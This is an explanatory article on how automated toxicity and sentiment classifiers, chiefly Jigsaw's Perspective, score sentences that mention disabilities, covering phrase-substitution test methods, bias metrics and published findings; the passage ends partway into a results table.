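# Disability terms and toxicity scores in automated comment moderation

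## What toxicity scores are and how comment sections use them

A toxicity score is a computer program's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a piece of text rude or disrespectful. The program is a text classifier, which learns to sort texts into categories by training on many examples that people have already sorted. News sites, forums and gaming platforms use the scores to decide which comments to publish at once, which ones a human moderator should check first, and which ones should prompt a warning to the writer.

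Researchers have found that mentioning a disability can raise the toxicity score of a harmless sentence. A site that acts on high scores may then hold back what disabled people write about their own lives. Much of the evidence concerns one classifier, Perspective.

Google and its unit Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?*). *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews with people involved, traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Publishers also struggled with the volume of comments. New York Times moderators read an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about 10 percent of its articles to comments, according to Google's launch announcement, *When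 computers learn to swear*.

### From a comment to a number

Perspective is an API (application programming interface), a service that other programs call over the internet. A site sends it text and receives a score. In the example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, the sample comment scores 0.9 out of 1.0.

Toxicity scores are based on human judgments. According to Jigsaw's documentation, reproduced on the software vendor ModsysML's page *Google*, between three and ten paid raters read each training comment and marked whether it was toxic. The share who said yes became the comment's label, so a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic was labeled 0.6. In training, the software adjusts its internal settings until its outputs come close to these labels, and it then uses those settings to score unrated comments. Nobody writes a rule for each word. Rieder and Skop describe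 the result as a kind of statistical "if-then", in which certain words and combinations of words raise the score.

Jigsaw has changed its scoring model over the years. The version that Rieder and Skop described turned each word into a long list of numbers representing its meaning and fed those lists to a neural network. Lees, Tran and colleagues presented a replacement in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). It processes the individual bytes of a text in blocks of one to four, which helps it handle misspellings and emoji better. They trained it on 38 million labelled records in many languages, with far more in English than in any other.

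Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists six other attributes, each with its own score: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit. Jigsaw also built eight experimental attributes, including "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject", from the New York Times's moderation records, so they reflect one newspaper's idea of a good comment section.

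In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions to raters required only one of the two. They also question whether toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. Some readers leave and others stay to argue, so the effect depends on the reader as well as the comment.

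Perspective receives only the text of a comment, with no information about the writer, the readers or the conversation. In an invented example, a disabled woman might write "We cripples have to stick together" to a friend as a joke, and a stranger might post the same words under her photograph to mock her. Both comments get the same score. The API had a field for context, but the documentation said that filling it in would not change the result. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text.

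Jigsaw knew about the problem. Jigsaw's *Research*, a list of the team's datasets and papers, includes the finding that context can make a post seem more or less toxic, and that a significant share of ratings can flip when raters do not see that context. But giving classifiers the same context did not make them more accurate.

### What 0.6 means

A toxicity score estimates how likely a comment is to be harmful, not how severe the harm is, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that a comment is 60 percent harmful. In *Moderate text*, the documentation for its moderation tool, Google Cloud gives the example that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more violent.

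It is unclear whether a score of 0.6 means a 60 percent chance that a comment is toxic. Jigsaw described scores in roughly that way in its documentation, where a score of 0.9 meant that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues report, citing Jigsaw's 2017 release notes, that the company normalised scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike in any ordinary comment section.

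The difference is large. Suppose that the score *s* were exactly right on the balanced dataset, so that 60 percent of the texts scoring 0.6 there were toxic. On a site where the true share of toxic comments is *p*, the chance that a comment with score *s* is toxic would be

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*)).

As an illustration, if one comment in twenty is toxic (*p* = 0.05), a comment that scores 0.6 has about a 7 percent chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has about a 32 percent chance. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that the scores match any real quantity closely enough for this calculation to be accurate.

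Typical scores are far below 0.6. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective on some 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries in September 2022. The median score was about 0.02 outside the German-speaking countries and 0.075 within them. To test whether German speakers were ruder, the team machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, and the median fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Scores for Italian tweets hardly changed after the same treatment, so translation alone does not seem to explain the drop. Something about German text other than its content was raising the score.

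A score can reasonably support a comparison between two texts that differ in a known way, if the same version of the same classifier scored both. The version matters because Jigsaw did not always announce when it retrained Perspective.

### Toxicity, hate speech and sentiment

Toxicity covers rudeness towards anyone about anything, while hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by religion, ethnicity or disability. "Nobody asked you, moron" is toxic but hardly hate speech, whereas "Deaf people should not be allowed to raise children" is hateful but contains no rude words. Perspective's identity attack attribute comes closest to hate speech, and some researchers use it as a substitute. Others have used the general toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility without saying that these differ from toxicity. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues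 cite, Perspective's scores poorly matched human coders' judgments of which tweets by members of the US Congress were uncivil. The best result was an F1 score of 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

A sentiment score, usually from −1 to +1, estimates how negative or positive a text is. "My hearing aid died and I missed my sister's whole speech" is negative but not toxic. A classifier that rates sentences about disability as negative is therefore making a different mistake from one that rates them as toxic, though researchers often test for both.

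### Who used Perspective, and what replaces it

The New York Times built a tool that uses toxicity scores to rank comments for its moderators and approve those most likely to pass a manual review. Coral, a commenting system that many newspapers use, warns commenters when a comment scores above a set level and lets them reword it. The default level in an earlier version was 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. The gaming platform FACEIT used scores to issue warnings and bans, which users could appeal to a human. Jigsaw made Tune, a browser extension that let readers set how much toxicity they wanted to see.

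Jigsaw (2021) reported in a February press release that Perspective received 500 million requests a day. Traffic probably grew after that, although Hartmann and colleagues call this figure the peak. A later, undated page, Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, reports almost two billion uses a day by more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. In the 2021 release, a New York Times editor said the tool had helped the paper open about a third more articles to comments, whereas the later page says the number tripled. The two figures may refer to different periods. Researchers also used Perspective to measure abuse online, to filter the text on which companies train language models, and to grade what those models write.

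Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and says the company will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will still be able to study some of its behaviour.

Several large companies offer alternatives:

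- **OpenAI** has a free moderation service, which OpenAI continues to offer for text and images. It returns scores for categories such as harassment and hate. The category list reproduced in a web guide, *OpenAI Moderation API*, includes disability status among the grounds for hate.
- **Amazon** still documents a toxicity detector in its Comprehend language service, under the name AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. The company closed three other Comprehend features to new customers on 30 April 2026, but AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* says that the rest are unaffected.
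- **Microsoft** is retiring its older tool, Azure Content Moderator, in early 2027, according to Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation*. The replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, grades hate, sexual, violent and self-harm content by level of severity, as Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains.
- **Google Cloud** has a text moderation service, with no announced closing date in its documentation. Its categories include "toxic", "derogatory" and also "health", which covers medical conditions and support groups. A comment about living with an illness could thus score high on "health" without being abusive in any way.

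These services measure different things, so a 0.6 from one has no fixed equivalent in another, and a result about Perspective does not necessarily apply to its successors. But Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, is related to Perspective, since it was trained on comments published by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier over-flags, or produces a false positive, when it marks a harmless comment as toxic, such as "I'm blind, and I'd watch this channel every day if it had audio description" under a video. It under-flags, or produces a false negative, when it lets a toxic comment pass, such as "Couldn't he find a bride who can stand up?" under a wedding photograph. The second comment is cruel because of what it implies, though none of its words is offensive by itself.

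If a site lowers the score at which it acts on comments, it catches more abuse but also more harmless comments, and raising the score has the opposite effect. Either error can harm disabled people, by silencing them when harmless comments are caught or by exposing them to insults when abuse is missed. Jigsaw's research initiative, Conversation AI, acknowledged early on that its models would make both errors. It advised against using them for automated moderation because they made too many mistakes, and suggested using them to help human moderators choose what to review.

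### "A person who is deaf" and "a deaf person"

English has two common ways to mention someone's disability. Person-first wording puts the person before the disability, as in "a person who is deaf" or "a person with autism". Identity-first wording puts the disability first, as in "a deaf person" or "an autistic person". Disabled people disagree about which is better, partly because they disagree about what a disability is.

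Supporters of person-first wording say that a disability is one fact about someone among many. The wording spread in the United States from the 1970s, with strong support from people with intellectual disabilities. They had grown up hearing others refer to them by little more than a diagnosis, and they insisted on the word "person" to demand respect.

Many deaf and autistic people prefer "deaf person" or "autistic person" to phrases like "person with autism", because they see deafness or autism as part of who they are, much as a nationality might be. They feel that the longer phrase separates them from the disability as if it were shameful. Many Deaf people capitalize the word to show that they mean a community with its own language. In Britain, activists often prefer "disabled people" for a different reason. They believe that society disables people, for example through stairs and missing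 captions.

Preferences vary between groups and individuals. Both wordings are ordinary and respectful, but a classifier processes them as different strings of text and can give them different scores.

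## How swapping one phrase measures the effect of a disability term

A comment that mentions a disability may get a high toxicity score for many reasons, such as containing a swear word or being an angry reply to someone else. To find out what the disability term itself contributes, researchers change one phrase in a sentence, leave the rest as it was, and compare the classifier's scores for the two versions. This substitution test requires no access to the classifier's code or training data, so outsiders can run it on a commercial service such as Perspective.

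Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw described an early form of the test in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They had noticed that toxicity classifiers gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". They wrote short templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and filled the blank with dozens of identity terms, including "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". Later researchers extended the method to real comments, and a group at Google applied it to a long list of disability terms.

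### From a sentence to a score shift

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google started with 1,000 random Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. For example, "I think she won the race" (an invented sentence) would become "I think a deaf person won the race", then "I think a wheelchair user won the race", and so on. They used Perspective to score the original and every new version, subtracted the original's score from each new version's score, and averaged the differences.

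Pronouns are convenient words to replace. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) point out that many languages have only a few, so a researcher can easily list them all. They developed this procedure in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* to study the names of famous people. Searching for sentences that contain particular names would have been riskier, because the sentences would reflect the culture and social group of the people named.

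The 56 phrases came from the style guides of three US organizations. Under those guides, 22 are recommended and 34 are not. The non-recommended phrases range from slurs to "a disabled person", the wording that many British activists prefer. An average over that list therefore mixes phrases that warrant closer review by a moderator with others that don't.

In symbols, let *f* be the classifier, *x* the comparison sentence, and *x*ₜ the same sentence with the disability term *t* in the slot. Then

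score shift = *f*(*x*ₜ) − *f*(*x*).

A positive score shift means the term raised the toxicity score. For sentiment scores, a negative shift is the harmful one, because it means the classifier rates the sentence as more negative.

### A worked example

*Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, includes a set of Perspective scores that other researchers often repeat. The scores date from 2019 or shortly before, and Jigsaw has since replaced the model that produced them. The table adds the shifts in score relative to two comparison sentences.

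| Sentence | Toxicity score | Shift from "I am a person" | Shift from "I am a tall person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am a person. | 0.08 | – | +0.05 |
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 | −0.05 | – |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 | +0.36 | +0.41 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 | +0.54 | +0.59 |

Adding "tall" lowered the toxicity score slightly, so an extra adjective does not by itself raise it. Adding "blind" or "deaf" raised the score by more than 0.3.

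Hutchinson and colleagues note that whether such a shift matters to the writer depends on the site's threshold. A site that acts on scores above 0.5 would flag only the sentence about mental illness. At 0.4, it would also flag the deaf writer's sentence. At 0.8, once the default in the Coral commenting system, it would flag none of them, but a deaf person who wrote something mildly irritable would start much closer to the threshold than a tall person who wrote the same thing.

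The study also gives scores for a second sentence, "I will fight for people". It scored 0.14 as written, 0.29 with "people who are blind", 0.42 with "people who are deaf" and 0.54 with "people with mental illnesses". The terms rank in the same order as before, but the shifts are smaller, at 0.15, 0.28 and 0.40. For blindness, the shift is half as large as in the "I am a ..." sentence. However, the phrase also changed from "a blind person" to "people who are blind", so it is unclear from these two sentences alone whether the new phrase or the rest of the sentence reduced the shift.

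### Average shift and spread

The shift in toxicity score varies from sentence to sentence, so researchers summarize it over many sentences. Prabhakaran and colleagues defined a set of measures to do this and called the method perturbation sensitivity analysis, where "perturbation" means the swap.

Their basic measure is the average shift of one term over all the sentences in the test set *X*:

average shift of *t* = (1/|*X*|) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₜ) − *f*(*x*)],

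where |*X*| is the number of sentences and the sum runs over all of them. With just the two sentences above, the average shift for blindness is (0.31 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.23. The measure keeps the sign of each shift, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A term that raises one sentence's score by 0.10 and lowers another's by 0.10 has an average shift of zero.

The spread shows how much it matters which term a writer uses. For each sentence, the researcher takes the standard deviation of the scores that the different terms produce, and then averages over the sentences:

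spread = (1/|*X*|) × Σ SD[*f*(*x*ₜ)],

where SD is the standard deviation across all the terms *t*. The scores of the three "I am a ..." sentences about disability, 0.39, 0.44 and 0.62, have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The comparison sentence plays no part in this calculation. A classifier that added exactly 0.3 to the score of every sentence about disability, whatever the term, would have a spread of zero and would still be badly biased. The spread is therefore useful only alongside the average shift.

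Prabhakaran and colleagues tried the measures on the names of controversial public figures, using 1,000 comments from each of four sources: two sets of Facebook comments, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. The toxicity spread was a little over 0.02 in all four. On Reddit, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. These differences are modest, but the gap between the highest and lowest score for the same comment averaged more than 0.10. The gap could be larger in individual sentences. For example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

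Changing the name also shifted the score less in comments that already scored high, with a correlation of −0.48 between a comment's original score and the size of the shift. One likely reason is that a score cannot go above 1, so a comment at 0.95 has little room to rise. The average shift therefore depends partly on the test set, and the same classifier will tend to look less biased when tested on insults than on polite remarks.

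### Label distance

Many sites only need to know whether a comment is above or below the threshold. Label distance measures how much a swap changes the set of comments above it. Let *A* be the set of sentences that reach the threshold before the swap, and *B* the set that reach it afterwards. Label distance is the Jaccard distance between these sets:

label distance = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

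To calculate the distance, researchers divide the number of sentences that score above the threshold both before and after the swap by the number that do so at least once, then subtract the result from 1. The distance is 0 if the same sentences are above the threshold both times, and 1 if no sentence is above it both times. Researchers calculate the distance for each term and average the results.

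The formula leaves out sentences that score below the threshold both before and after the swap, which makes the measure easy to misread. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 sentences at two thresholds, and at each threshold the swap moves three sentences above it and one below it.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the swap | 200 | 4 |
| Flagged after the swap | 202 | 6 |
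| Flagged both times | 199 | 3 |
| Flagged at least once | 203 | 7 |
| Sentences that changed sides | 4 | 4 |
| Label distance | 4/203 ≈ 0.02 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |

In both columns, the swap changed the labels of four sentences in a thousand. The label distance is almost thirty times as large in the second column because the classifier flagged so few sentences there. If it flagged none before the swap and one afterwards, the distance would be 1, the maximum. If it flagged none either time, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the researcher would have to decide what to report.

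For the names of public figures, Prabhakaran and colleagues found label distances between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. They interpreted this to mean that roughly 10 to 40 percent of the comments labeled toxic, not of all comments, changed label. The distances stayed high at high thresholds even though the names shifted the scores of toxic comments less. This may be partly because fewer comments were flagged at those thresholds.

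*Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) tested sentiment and toxicity classifiers on disability terms and found a more extreme case. For one version of Toxic-BERT, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data, clinical terms such as "hearing loss" had an average shift of only 0.01 but a label distance of 0.93. These numbers can both be correct if the classifier flagged hardly any of the test sentences, which were mostly mild remarks about neighbors, friends and dinners. The paper describes a sentiment tool's label distance of 0.17 as 17 percent of the sentences changing from positive to negative. The formula does not support that reading, because it ignores every sentence outside the two sets and counts changes in both directions.

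### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, approached the same problem by asking how the score would change if a comment named a different group. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a counterfactual is the version of the comment with the other group's word in it. A classifier has counterfactual token fairness if, for every comment *x* and every counterfactual *x*′,

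|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the researcher sets. The average of these absolute differences is the counterfactual token fairness gap. In their own baseline classifier, "Some people are gay" scored 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02, a gap of 0.96.

Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative shifts from canceling out, but it discards their direction. A gap of 0.36 between "a blind person" and "a tall person" would be the same if "a tall person" had the higher score.

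Other researchers use the name for a signed difference, and its sign can be the opposite of the score shift's. In *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) subtract the score of the sentence about the marginalized group from the score of the sentence about the dominant group. A negative result therefore means that the marginalized group's term got the higher score. The 2019 scores for "blind" and "tall" give a score shift of +0.36, but a difference of −0.36 by the audit's convention.

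### Choosing the comparison phrase

All these measures depend on a comparison phrase, and no phrase is perfectly neutral. In the worked example, comparing against "a tall person" instead of "a person" added 0.05 to every shift. That hardly matters for shifts of 0.3 or more, but it is five times the size of a 0.01 shift.

Pronouns are much shorter than the phrases that replace them, so Hutchinson and colleagues included "a person without a disability" as a check. Its average toxicity shift was 0.00, which suggests that replacing a pronoun with a longer phrase about a person does not by itself raise the toxicity score. But the same phrase lowered the sentiment classifier's score by 0.05, about as much as the recommended disability terms did on average, so a sentiment shift of that size is weak evidence of bias against disability. Subtracting the check phrase's shift from the others could correct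 for this, but the check phrase also contains the word "disability". If the word itself lowers the score, the subtraction would hide part of the effect.

Venkit and colleagues compared sentences containing disability terms with versions that used words for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical" and "allistic" (not autistic), versions that used five common adjectives ("good", "new", "great", "big" and "high"), and versions with no group word. Two of the adjectives are words of praise, which a sentiment classifier should score higher than a neutral description, so a gap between "great" and "deaf" is weak evidence of the disability term's effect. The versions without a group word are a fairer baseline.

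In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues pair "disabled" with "abled" and "disability" with "ability". "Abled" is rare outside discussions of disability, and "ability" is not the opposite of "disability" in most sentences. For example, "She lives on disability benefits" makes no sense if "disability" is replaced with "ability".

### Length, grammar and meaning

A swap can also change a sentence's length. Replacing "he" with "a person who walks with a limp", for example, adds six words. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments in their training data tended to be short and that their classifiers were sensitive to length. The recommended phrases on the Google group's list average about four and a half words and the non-recommended ones just over three, so a classifier that associates short texts with toxicity might give the recommended phrases lower toxicity scores because they are longer,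 rather than because they are more polite. Comparing them with a phrase of similar length that doesn't mention disability, such as "a person who works in a bank", would help separate the effect of length from that of the disability term.

Some swaps break the grammar. Replacing "she" in "she was late" with "the deaf", one of the non-recommended phrases, produces "the deaf was late". The score may then reflect the odd English as well as the term. Venkit and colleagues corrected their template sentences by hand. The template "I am a ___ student" has to become something like "I am a student with hearing loss" to fit the phrase "hearing loss". This fixes the grammar but moves other words, so the two versions differ in more than the swapped phrase.

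Swapping a phrase can change a sentence's meaning even when the result is grammatical. "He said he was tired" is about one man, but "He said a deaf person was tired" is about two people. The swap can also turn a harmless remark into an insult. A football fan's question "Is he refereeing this match?" becomes "Is a blind person refereeing this match?", which is a familiar jibe, so a higher toxicity score would be reasonable. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with names, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get equal sentiment scores. They argue that trends over a large and varied set of sentences still reveal bias, which is plausible if only a minority of swaps change the meaning this way.

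Garg and colleagues point out that swapping an identity term can change whether a comment is toxic: "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. They expected such cases to be more common among toxic comments, so they analyzed harmless comments separately. They also trained a classifier to give nearly equal scores whatever the identity term. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged that in 27 of these the identity term affected whether the comment was toxic.

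Swapping one phrase is also a problem in longer comments, which often refer to a disability more than once. In "She's deaf, so we signed all evening", replacing "deaf" with "blind" makes little sense unless "signed" changes too. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that researchers had mostly tested their methods on short texts or texts with a single identity term, and proposes changing several words together.

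### Templates and real comments

Templates avoid many of these problems. Because researchers write the sentences themselves, they can make them grammatical, control their meaning, and know which ones are harmless. "I am a deaf person" is not toxic, so a classifier that flags it has made a mistake. Templates also let researchers test first-person sentences, which matters because people often mention their own disabilities. The sentences from Reddit use "he" or "she", so they don't test this.

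But templates are short and blunt. Most ableist remarks don't sound like the toxic templates in Jigsaw's set, which include "I hate all ___" and "___ people are gross and universally terrible". In a three- or four-word sentence, the identity term also makes up a large part of the text the classifier scores. This may help explain why the "I am a ..." sentences show shifts above 0.3, while the average shift for recommended phrases in the Reddit sentences was about 0.01.

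The results also depend on how the researcher words the template. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 43 variants of five Jigsaw templates with much the same meaning, for example changing "[name] is a ..." to "[name] can be described as a ...". They then measured how far a classifier's error rates for individual identity terms differed from its overall error rates. With the new wording, this measure of bias fell by 25 percent for false positives and rose by 127 percent for false negatives. In a separate test of gender bias in a sentiment classifier, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether the classifier favored men, women or neither. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings with a wider set of models. Neither result concerns disability specifically, but both are a reason to distrust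 an exact figure from a handful of templates.

Even the direction of a measured bias can depend on the test sentences. *Double Perturbation* (2021) describes a classifier whose bias between "actor" and "actress" reversed when the test included similar sentences as well as the original ones.

Real comments are more varied than templates, and the gap measured on them can be larger or smaller. For harmless comments, Garg and colleagues found a somewhat larger average gap on templates (0.18) than on real forum comments (0.14). For toxic comments, the gap was smaller on templates (0.06) than on real comments (0.24). The toxic templates are so plainly abusive that the identity term adds little, whereas in a real comment the term may account for much of the insult.

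Natural sentences usually are not labeled as toxic or harmless, so a higher score after a swap may be an error or a correct response to a changed meaning. Human ratings can provide the labels. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released nearly two million comments that people had rated for toxicity, 450,000 of which were also labeled with the identities they mentioned. Researchers can use such data to check whether harmless comments about a group score higher than toxic comments about other things. If they do, no single threshold will separate harmless from toxic, though a well-chosen one still can when the shift in scores is smaller. However, the comments differ in far more than one phrase, so this comparison measures how well the classifier treats real comments about a group but does not isolate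 the effect of the identity term.

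## What the substitution tests found

Two groups of researchers have run substitution tests on a wide range of disability terms. Hutchinson and colleagues tested Perspective and Google's sentiment classifier in about 2019, and Venkit and colleagues published results for six tools in 2023. In both studies, some disability terms raised toxicity scores in otherwise unchanged sentences. But the average rise was mostly far smaller than in the "I am a ..." examples, and it varied greatly from term to term. Some of the largest rises came from wording that many readers would find offensive anyway.

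### 56 phrases in 1,000 Reddit sentences

When Hutchinson and colleagues replaced "he" or "she" with recommended phrases, Perspective's toxicity score rose by 0.007 on average. Non-recommended phrases raised it by 0.057, about eight times as much. The table gives the average shifts by type of disability, sorted from the highest toxicity shift for recommended phrases to the lowest. The last two columns give the sentiment results, where a negative number means the classifier rated the sentence as more negative.

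| Type of disability | Toxicity, recommended | Toxicity, non-recommended | Sentiment, recommended | Sentiment, non-recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Hearing | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Chronic illness | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Down's syndrome | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Mental health | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Short stature | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
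| Cognitive (e.g. dyslexia) | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Physical (e.g. paraplegia) | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Unspecified | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Epilepsy | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Mobility | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Cerebral palsy | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| No disability (check) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Hutchinson and colleagues found that non-recommended phrases for disability raised the average toxicity score in all twelve categories. Recommended phrases raised it in only six, made no difference in three and lowered it slightly in the other three. For example, a sentence with "a person with cerebral palsy" scored slightly lower for toxicity than the same sentence with "he" or "she". The paper's statement that all categories of disability are associated with some degree of toxicity is therefore true only of the non-recommended phrases.

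Six of the recommended categories contain a single phrase. "Sight", for example, contains only "a blind person", so its result of 0.04 may not apply to "a visually impaired person". "Hearing" combines "a deaf person" with "a person who is deaf", which hides any difference between identity-first and person-first wording.

For sight and chronic illness, Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to the wording that style guides recommend than to the non-recommended wording. "A person who is chronically ill" raised the score by 0.03, while "an invalid" raised it by 0.01.

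These shifts are small. Most recommended disability phrases changed the score about as much as a controversial public figure's name did in the tests by Prabhakaran and colleagues. Only "a blind person" may have changed it slightly more.

### Why the averages are so far below 0.54

In the example sentence "I am a person with mental illness", naming the condition raised Perspective's score by 0.54. The recommended mental health phrases raised scores by only 0.02 on average in the Reddit sentences.

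Averaging different phrases explains only a small part of the gap. The mental health category also includes depression, schizophrenia and "a mental health disability", which may have had less effect than "a person with a mental illness". But even if those three had no effect, "a person with a mental illness" would have averaged only about 0.08.

The surrounding sentence probably matters more, because a Reddit sentence about a football match or a bad landlord contains many other words that affect the score. Some Reddit sentences were also rude before the substitution, so their scores had less room to rise.

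Falls in toxicity scores for some sentences also offset rises for others. Hutchinson and colleagues presented the short sentences as examples of the problem and may have picked ones that showed it clearly. If so, typical short sentences would show smaller shifts.

A low average doesn't rule out large effects on some comments. An average of 0.007 over 1,000 sentences could mean that every score rose by 0.007, which would matter to almost nobody, or that 20 scores rose by 0.35 and the rest stayed the same, in which case a site might hold back several harmless comments. Hutchinson and colleagues published averages with error bars but did not count how many sentences crossed a threshold, so their results don't show which is closer to the truth.

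### When a higher toxicity score is correct

Jigsaw defines toxicity partly as rudeness and disrespect, so a toxicity classifier should score slurs higher than neutral terms. The only non-recommended phrase for Down's syndrome, "a mongoloid", is an obsolete medical term that is now an insult. It raised the toxicity score by 0.14, compared with 0.02 for "a person with Down's syndrome". In the 2019 version of the study, Hutchinson and colleagues say that the model had learned some desirable behaviors as well as undesirable ones.

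The average of 0.057 for non-recommended phrases therefore does not measure bias, and neither do the averages for single categories. The 0.04 average for unspecified disabilities covers both "a disabled person" and "a cripple", so it could result from a large rise for the slur and none for the ordinary phrase, or from similar rises for both.

Some of the rises may be too small. The phrases for physical disabilities include "a hunchbacked person", yet their average rise was only 0.02. They also include "a paraplegic" and "a quadriplegic", which some people use to describe themselves, so a low average is partly desirable.

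The results for recommended phrases are easier to interpret. A respectful phrase should not by itself raise a sentence's toxicity score, so an increase is an error unless the swap changed the sentence's meaning.

### Sentiment scores

Google's sentiment classifier rated the sentences slightly more negative after the swap, by 0.04 on average for recommended phrases and 0.06 for non-recommended ones. The sentiment scale is twice as wide as the toxicity scale, so a shift of a given size covers half as much of its range.

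In four categories, the recommended phrases lowered the sentiment score more than the non-recommended ones. The gap was largest for Down's syndrome, where "a person with Down's syndrome" lowered the score by 0.14 and the slur lowered it by 0.01. Perspective, however, gave the slur the worse score. Recommended phrases for mobility, such as "a wheelchair user", lowered the sentiment score by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for phrases such as "a person confined to a wheelchair".

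One possible reason is that the respectful phrase names a medical condition, and people often mention medical conditions when they write about illness and hardship. The slur is rare in modern writing, so the classifier may have learned little about it. Hutchinson and colleagues did not test this explanation for individual phrases.

Replacing "he" or "she" with "a person without a disability" also lowered the sentiment score, by 0.05. Of the twelve kinds of recommended phrase, only those for Down's syndrome, mobility, chronic illness and cerebral palsy lowered it more. For the other eight, the test gives little reason to think the classifier was reacting to the particular disability.

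Hutchinson and colleagues note that sites don't typically use sentiment classifiers for moderation. Organizations often use them to track public attitudes, so the more likely harm is a distorted picture of opinion. A charity that used one to follow discussion of Down's syndrome, for example, might conclude that people were more hostile than they were.

### The BITS test

Venkit and colleagues built a set of test sentences called BITS (Bias Identification Test in Sentiment) from ten templates. Five are neutral, such as "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden", and five contain a word for an emotion or an event, as in "The dinner with my ___ sibling was ___". Filling in all the terms produced 1,920 sentences, which the researchers compared with control sentences that had no group word.

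The substitution tests used two sets of disability terms. The clinical terms were "autism spectrum disorder", "attention deficit disorder", "depression", "hearing loss" and "visual impairment". The everyday terms were "autistic", "deaf", "blind", "physically handicapped" and "mentally handicapped". The researchers chose the everyday terms because they were common in a sample of 2,000 tweets about disability.

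The team also collected posts about disability from Twitter and a Reddit forum for disabled people, and replaced the words "disability" and "disabled" with each of the terms. This produced 4,201 altered sentences.

They ran both sets of sentences through four sentiment tools and two toxicity classifiers. Two of the sentiment tools, VADER and TextBlob, are free and mainly look words up in a dictionary of preset scores. The other two were Google's and a version of DistilBERT, a small neural language model. The toxicity classifiers were the "original" and "unbiased" versions of Toxic-BERT from the Detoxify library. The developers trained the "unbiased" version on comments that Jigsaw released for a competition on reducing bias against identity terms.

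In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control sentences, one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 1 percent of the time. The template columns give average shifts, and the social media columns give average scores.

| Tool | Templates, clinical | Templates, everyday | Social media, clinical | Social media, everyday | Social media, non-disabled terms |
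|---|---|---|---|---|---|
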